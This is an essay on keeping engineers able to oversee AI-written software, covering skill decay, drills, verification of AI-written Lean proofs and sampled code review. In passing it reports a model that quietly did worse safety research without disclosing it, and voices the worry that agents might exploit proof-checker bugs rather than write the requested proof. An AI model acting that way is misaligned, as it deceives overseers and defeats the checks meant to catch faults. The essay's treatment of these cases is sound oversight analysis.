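An AI that diagnoses faults in code is most useful if it does not share the misunderstandings of the AI that wrote the code. As an invented example, suppose a coding agent leaves the same kind of fault in 100 programs. A checker that misses one in five of these faults would leave 20, while one that shares the agent's misunderstanding might miss four in five and leave 80.

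*From Vibes to Outages* (Kalache, 2025) describes AI-written tests that repeated the flawed logic of the AI-written code they were meant to check. For example, a model that misreads a rule about refunds can write the wrong program and then a test that approves it. Using a second company's model may not be enough to prevent this. Kalumin and Deshpande tested two models from different companies, and neither wrote any checks without a list of the rules. The two teams' discoveries in PHP were also only partly independent, since both teams used GPT-5.6 Sol.

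Lu and colleagues' results suggest that changing the model may matter less than changing the framework, the software that controls which tools the model has and how it proceeds. The mix of diagnostic mistakes varied less between models in the same framework than between frameworks. However, they studied how agents investigate failures and did not test whether a model overlooks faults in its own code.

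A live failure supplies some evidence that neither model produced. If a customer gets two refunds, the bank's record shows both, however the models that wrote and checked the code interpreted the refund rule. Diagnosis is therefore a somewhat more independent check than reviewing code before release. But the model diagnosing the failure still selects which evidence to examine and how to describe it. OpenAI also reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

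### What a person needs to know to judge a diagnosis

Checking an explanation can take much less knowledge than finding it. Few people would think of comparing labels when a currency service stops, but anyone who can run two commands can compare them once a model suggests it. A reproducer is better still, because the person can run it, apply the proposed repair and run it again without trusting the model's explanation.

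Someone still has to know whether the reproducer triggers the same failure or a different one that looks similar. Cloudflare's first theory about its crashes fitted the evidence but was wrong. Claude stopped Vendetect from crashing, but only someone who knew what the tool should produce could see that it now produced nothing. To judge a diagnosis, a person needs to know what the system is supposed to do and what else could have caused the symptoms. Identifying other possible causes usually requires some knowledge of the lower layer.

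Some failures can't be reproduced on demand, as with OpenAI's faulty host. A person can then ask the model to predict, for example, which machines will crash next, and wait to see whether it is right. This requires failures to keep occurring, and a small company may have too few.

Engineers may also lack the usual second opinion, from the colleague who wrote the code. In Maestro's *AI Fails Like We Do* (2026), Kalache describes finding that colleague and sitting down together as the oldest method in incident response. The records still show a name, but that person may have only prompted an assistant and may not know how the code works.

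### Fewer incidents to learn from

Even a good AI diagnostician could leave engineers less able to check it. InfoQ (2026) describes this as the Leftover Principle, in which automation takes the routine work and leaves people the cases it cannot solve. Suppose an engineer used to handle 50 incidents a year, 5 of them hard, and AI takes over 40 of the easy ones. The engineer now handles only 10 incidents a year, half of them hard, and so gets a fifth of the practice. The engineer may also join only after the AI has failed, without having followed the incident.

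Great Circle (2026) adds that people lose familiarity before they lose skill. An engineer who worked on a service last week might notice that a reading looks odd today, but nobody notices if AI did that work. PagerDuty, which sells incident management software, predicts a similar pattern when AI reviews AI-written code. It expects reviews to be "better on average and worse in the tail", the rare bad cases that wake people up.

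*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, made this argument about industrial automation. It warned that automatic systems worked partly because former manual operators watched over them, and that later operators would not have the same skills. A speaker in an InfoQ talk quotes the warning and compares the situation to compilers, since hardly anyone writes assembly now.

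The comparison also gives reason to worry less, because specialists and a few determined engineers still explained the compilers' bugs after most programmers stopped writing assembly. On Schmidt's view of absorption, AI would gradually take over the hard incidents too, and most companies would no longer need people to handle them. Many routine incidents probably teach very little after the first few, so losing them may do less harm than the numbers suggest. People were also struggling before AI arrived. Google's *AI in SRE* describes operations with petabytes of unstructured data, far more than anyone could read during an outage, and presents its agents as adding to human expertise.

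Palcuie suggests that there may still be plenty of incidents. If AI makes software cheaper to write, companies may write more of it and make it more complex, so more of it will fail. Whether engineers learn from those failures would depend on how much of the investigation they still do.

None of these arguments is based on measurements of engineers over several years. The learning experiments and the colonoscopy study make a loss of skill plausible, but nobody seems to have tested engineers before and after a company handed its incidents to AI. The prediction that AI will take over the hard cases is also untested, and it fails at least when the AI service itself goes down. Palcuie's job includes fixing Claude when it is unavailable to help.

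## Ways to keep people able to oversee AI-written systems

When AI takes over routine incidents, engineers keep the hard ones and lose most of their practice. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the same problem in industrial plants. Designers automated what they could and left operators to take over when something went wrong, but operators who only watch the controls get worse at using them. Because a fault also makes a plant harder to control, taking over requires more skill than average, and an operator who is out of practice probably has less.

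Bainbridge argued that operators' knowledge fades too, because people best remember what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the results, and they probably won't understand or remember much classroom teaching without practical exercises. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing recently. Those who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it, but someone who answers an alarm has to act quickly on very little information.

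Telling people to watch the automation more carefully doesn't help much. Even highly motivated people can't pay close attention to a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. If they have to write down the readings, they can copy the numbers without taking them in. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, it is hard to see how a person could judge those decisions. An engineer who spends all day approving a coding agent's changes is in a similar position.

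### Practice without the automation

Bainbridge suggested that operators of an automated plant run it by hand for a short time in every shift, and added, "If this suggestion is laughable then simulator practice must be provided." Software companies can do both. In 2011 Netflix described Chaos Monkey, a fault-injection program that shut down the company's servers at random during working hours so that engineers would build services that could cope with failures. Google's engineers use an exercise called the Wheel of Misfortune, in which one person acts out a past outage and another has to diagnose it. A company could also have people investigate some minor incidents without AI.

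Hardly anyone seems to have measured whether such exercises make engineers better at finding faults. Aviation offers more evidence, as pilots have relied on automation for decades. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned that continuous use of automatic systems could make pilots slower to recover an aircraft that was getting into trouble. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) advises airlines to encourage manual flying when conditions permit, sometimes for a whole flight. The captain decides each time, considering factors such as weather, traffic and the crew's experience. The FAA advises against quotas, such as 10 hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

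*Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), from the European regulator EASA, is more cautious. Some European airlines require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever they can at lower altitudes. EASA recommends manual practice in training and, when feasible, on ordinary flights. But it wants airlines to check their flight data for any loss of precision and adjust their policies accordingly.

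Some skills seem to fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. Most could still read the instruments and handle the controls reasonably well, even though only two ever practised with all the main aids off. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks. A 1971 experiment found a similar pattern in pilots who didn't fly for four months.

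Other studies suggest that handling skills also fade. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hörmann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total experience did. In *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), Gillen had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. They flew all five below the standard for an American airline licence, although they believed they were still highly skilled, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, which published the study.

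Bainbridge predicted that an out-of-practice operator might overcorrect and make a plant swing back and forth. A speaker quoted in Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* reported seeing pilots do this to aircraft increasingly often, though this is one person's impression.

None of this shows that rules about manual practice prevent accidents, since pilots who practise more may also differ in other ways. But finding a software fault is more like recognising a failed instrument than steering a plane, so drills should probably make engineers work out a cause instead of rehearsing recovery commands. Gillen's result also suggests that companies shouldn't rely on engineers to say when they need practice.

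Keeping engineers in practice need not take much time. In the earlier example, AI took over 40 of an engineer's 50 yearly incidents and left 10. Suppose the engineer investigated 10 of those 40 by hand, and each took an hour instead of 10 minutes. This would double the engineer's practice for a little over eight extra hours a year. Some customers might wait longer for a repair, so it would make sense to choose incidents that do little harm, as pilots practise in good weather.

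Such practice could have helped AWS's engineers in the October 2025 outage, when they spent almost two hours finding a way to restart lease renewals. However, a drill would have prepared them only if somebody had anticipated that so many leases could expire together. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so trainers can at best teach general strategies, using faults that they know about and the trainee doesn't.

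### Specialists or everyone

It would be much cheaper to pay a few specialists to know each layer well and let everyone else bring them problems than to have everyone learn what the layers they use hide, as Spolsky thought they eventually must. Suppose a company gave each of its 1,000 engineers a 40-hour course on memory management. The course would take 40,000 hours, about as many as five specialists work in four years. Most of the engineers would then forget much of it because they would rarely need it.

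The Lean FRO employs people to develop Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. Their work includes the kernel, the program that decides whether to accept a proof. Lean's website lists the AI company Harmonic among its donors.

Ramana Kumar used AI to help produce a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and published it on 25 July 2026. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. According to de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report.

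That is fast, though Gopinathan's short reproducer made their job easier. Heartbleed was in released versions of OpenSSL for two years, when only one person worked on the library full time. A group like Lean's would have had more time to look for the missing check that caused it.

Specialists still need other people to notice a failure and report it to the right specialists. If Hicks's account of New Jersey's unemployment system is correct, officials appealed for COBOL programmers when the fault was in a Java website. Most engineers therefore need to know enough about the layers below to suspect the right one, but not how to repair it. Only AWS could set up a specialist group for its DNS automation. A company may also be tempted to cut such a group after several years without a serious failure.

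### Systems that people can inspect

Even a good specialist needs evidence to diagnose a failure. Bainbridge warned that automation can hide a fault by compensating for it until it can no longer do so, and concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously". In November 2026, Microsoft's traffic system compensated in this way by moving users off each gateway that hung, until the healthy gateways were overloaded too.

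In *AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less*, Majors (2026) suggests that engineers have always relied too much on reading code and too little on observing the running system. Majors co-founded a company that sells tools for observing running systems, but several of the earlier cases support the point. Cloudflare's engineers learned more from one core dump than from reading Netlink's code. In Microsoft's case, a record of how long tasks waited for each lock might have pointed to the cause within minutes.

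Keeping this evidence can take a lot of storage. A program that uses 64 GB of memory and crashes 12 times a day would produce about 280 TB of full core dumps a year. If engineers kept only the registers and the part of the stack in use, at perhaps 10 MB per crash, they would need about 44 GB a year. Core dumps can also contain passwords and private messages, so companies have to restrict access to them.

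Reproducible builds let people check that a program came from its published source code, because anyone who compiles the same source in the same way gets exactly the same file. A similar check, comparing the released xz packages with the public repository, could have helped expose the xz backdoor because the two differed. However, such packages often contain extra generated files, so a reviewer might have dismissed the difference as normal.

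A more readable account of what an agent has changed could also help reviewers. Bainbridge argued that if people must monitor a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them in a way and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. Feng and colleagues propose research on "specification-level diffing", which would compare what two versions of a program are meant to do. For example, it might show that refunds above £100 no longer need approval, whereas an ordinary comparison would list 600 changed lines. But someone would have to check that the summary matched the code. If the same model wrote both, it could make the same mistake in each.

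### A proof too long to read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take one person about 24 working years to read at ten seconds a line. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day.

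They could do this because the statement of the hypothesis is only two lines of Lean, which Sutherland (2026) reproduces in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The zeta function takes a complex number s, which has a real part and an imaginary part. According to the hypothesis, if the function equals zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. This statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had checked it carefully.

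Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains why somebody has to check a theorem's statement. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. If someone writes this in Lean for all natural numbers, the statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would still accept the statement as well-formed, although nobody could prove it.

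Dozens of people then compiled Alpöge's library and got the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was the one in Mathlib. Finally, several checkers written in different programming languages examined the exported proof, which was about 62 GB. One checker, con-leche, took just over three minutes on a large computer, and another, nanoda, took 28 minutes. Sutherland published the files and instructions so others could repeat the checks.

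A person who understands the statement and has good reason to trust the checkers can therefore rely on the proof without reading it, but may still not understand why the hypothesis is true. Kevin Buzzard had spent years leading a project to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean when AI agents did it in 11 days. Buzzard compiled and checked their 13 million lines, but said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

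### How far to trust the checkers

Kumar's false disproof also passed nanoda, a program written independently of Lean's kernel. De Moura explains that the disproof happened to exploit unrelated bugs in the two programs. Nanoda's developers had already fixed the one in nanoda, but Kumar had used a version from a week earlier.

The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson took this as evidence that second checkers aren't worth the trouble. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Paulson compares using them to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it has broken down too. Paulson knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error the main one had missed.

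Within days, however, an AI model specialising in cybersecurity found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. These mistakes came from a deliberate search and not from anyone's actual proof, but they show that a second checker can stop errors that get past the first. A second implementation helps only to the extent that it is independent. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developer had copied that part of the design.

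de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes a stronger safeguard. Claude wrote con-leche and, under close supervision from Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, proved that its method accepts only valid proofs. The proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and Lean's official kernel checked it. A bug in the software that compiles and runs con-leche could still cause a wrong answer, so Breitner used AI to translate it into Rust, a different language with its own compiler. This follows the same reasoning as Wheeler's test with a second compiler.

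The effort used AI and was also a response to it. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that people feared an agent might exploit one instead of writing the proof it was asked for. Breitner had not seen an agent do this without being told to.

### Why most software has no such statement

A few kinds of software do have a short statement of what they should do. One example is zlib, a widely used data compression library. In the talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026) described how an AI model rewrote zlib in the Lean programming language and proved that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original.

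Even this statement would hold for a program that copied the data without making it smaller, or for one that couldn't open files compressed by other software. The AI-written version also passed zlib's existing tests, which presumably check for some of these problems.

Payroll software is much harder to describe. A full description would have to include tax law, the company's contracts and what the staff expect to see on the screen, all of which change. A company's managers may also disagree about when a customer should get a refund, whereas mathematicians settled the definition of the zeta function long ago. Some mathematical statements are also long. Xena describes a proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the crucial ones carefully.

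Proving a few important properties is often more realistic than proving everything. AWS does this for Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. According to Lean's website, engineers write a simple model of Cedar in Lean and prove security properties of the model. They might prove, for example, that a rule forbidding access always overrides one that allows it. They also run the model alongside the production code to see whether the two agree. This comparison, a form of differential testing, can miss differences that no test triggers.

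The property "the clean-up never deletes the plan in use" is short, and anyone on the team could understand it. A tool that checked it against every possible ordering of two Enactors' steps would probably have found the race behind the AWS outage. Amazon's engineers wrote in 2015 that they had used this kind of method to find subtle bugs in DynamoDB and other services, but this race still got through. Writing a model for the tool to check takes time and skill, and somebody has to think of the property first.

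### Explaining a change before accepting it

When nobody can write down exactly what a program should do, a company can still ask whether the person submitting the code understands it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has begun to ask whether authors understand the papers they submit. *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI lets people produce papers on important problems without understanding them, and that such authors probably couldn't answer basic questions at the conference.

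STOC 2027 requires every submission to include a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the problem, the main ideas and the difficulties. *Author Video Instructions* lets authors prepare slides with AI, but a human author has to appear and give the talk. The committee still mainly judges the paper, and reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper just because the talk is poor.

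STOC lists 1,665 submissions. Watching every video once would take 555 to 833 hours, or about six to eight hours for each of the committee's 99 members. The organisers call the policy an experiment, and it is too early to know whether it works. An author could rehearse an AI-written explanation, and viewers can't ask questions during a recorded video.

A software team could use a live version. Before merging an AI-written change, an engineer would explain to a colleague, without the assistant's help, what the change does, what might go wrong and how they would notice. With Vendetect, a colleague who asked to see the tool's output after Claude's repair would have found immediately that there was none. This might also have helped in Amazon's March incident, if someone had asked where the AI tool's advice came from.

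If each explanation takes two people 15 minutes, explaining 100 changes a week would take 50 working hours, so most teams would have to save explanations for riskier changes. Explanations also wouldn't catch every fault. The people who wrote Microsoft's July update probably understood their code quite well but hadn't foreseen how it would behave on machines with more cores.

### What to teach first

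One proposal at the panel that Feng and colleagues studied was for universities to "invert the curriculum". Students would first learn to break down problems, write specifications and check whether a system works, and would learn low-level programming later. Other panellists objected that students who start with abstractions need to know what those abstractions stand for, or they won't recognise when a tool has gone wrong.

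Faced with the 201-query page from earlier, a student who had learned systems thinking first would probably know to test it with realistic amounts of data and look at the query log. One who had started with the fundamentals would be better able to explain why one join is faster than 200 small queries. Either could learn the rest later, if the course got to it.

Sekharan and Thiruvathukal would keep the fundamentals as building blocks. They want every student to learn fault injection and how to observe a running program, and they want final-year projects to include a written review of what went wrong. They add that students now also need to learn how to test for changes in behaviour, because a provider may replace a language model with one that accepts the same requests but interprets them differently.

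Neither side cites a trial that compared the two orders, so the dispute rests on opinion. Bainbridge's argument about classroom knowledge suggests that the order may matter less than whether students diagnose real faults. A teacher could plant one bug in a program's code, another in its database settings and a third in the runtime, and have students find all three. Such exercises take longer to mark than a multiple-choice test, and they would have to fit into the shrinking hours that the recommended curricula give to lower layers.

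### More code than people can read

All of these measures face the objection that people can't keep up. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, points out that developers read code at about the same speed as they did ten years ago, while AI has made writing it much faster. Suppose eight developers each spend five hours a week on reviews. If their team starts to produce three times as much code, they must each spend 15 hours or give every line a third of the attention. Woodruff thinks most teams end up giving each line less attention without deciding to.

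Woodruff cites figures from Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams. Where developers used AI heavily, production incidents per code change more than tripled, and the median review took about five times as long. Teams that use AI heavily may differ in other ways, so these figures don't show that AI-written code caused the incidents. Woodruff concedes that nobody can name a major outage caused by AI-written code, and that the failures of November 2026 came from systems people had written, reviewed and tested in the usual way.

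If careful review of all the code didn't prevent those failures, bringing it back wouldn't be enough. Oversight may instead require people to understand certain parts very well and leave the rest to tests, monitoring and automatic checks. In the Riemann proof, an extreme example, people checked a few lines closely and left 17 million to software.

Suppose coding agents make 1,000 changes a week and a team can study 100 of them properly. It might spend 40 of those reviews on changes to payments, permissions, data deletion and recovery tools, and choose the other 60 at random. If 5% of all changes contain a particular kind of mistake, the random reviews have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one of them. The team could then write a search for other instances of the mistake, as Carpenter did after the tun bug. But a mistake that occurs in only one change has a 6% chance of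 being among the 60.

The team also has to choose the 40 well. Few reviewers would have listed the test files that hid the xz backdoor. Microsoft's faulty update might not have made the list either, because it was only meant to fix an earlier problem. Choosing at random makes it harder for an attacker, or an AI model that behaves badly, to find a place where nobody ever looks.
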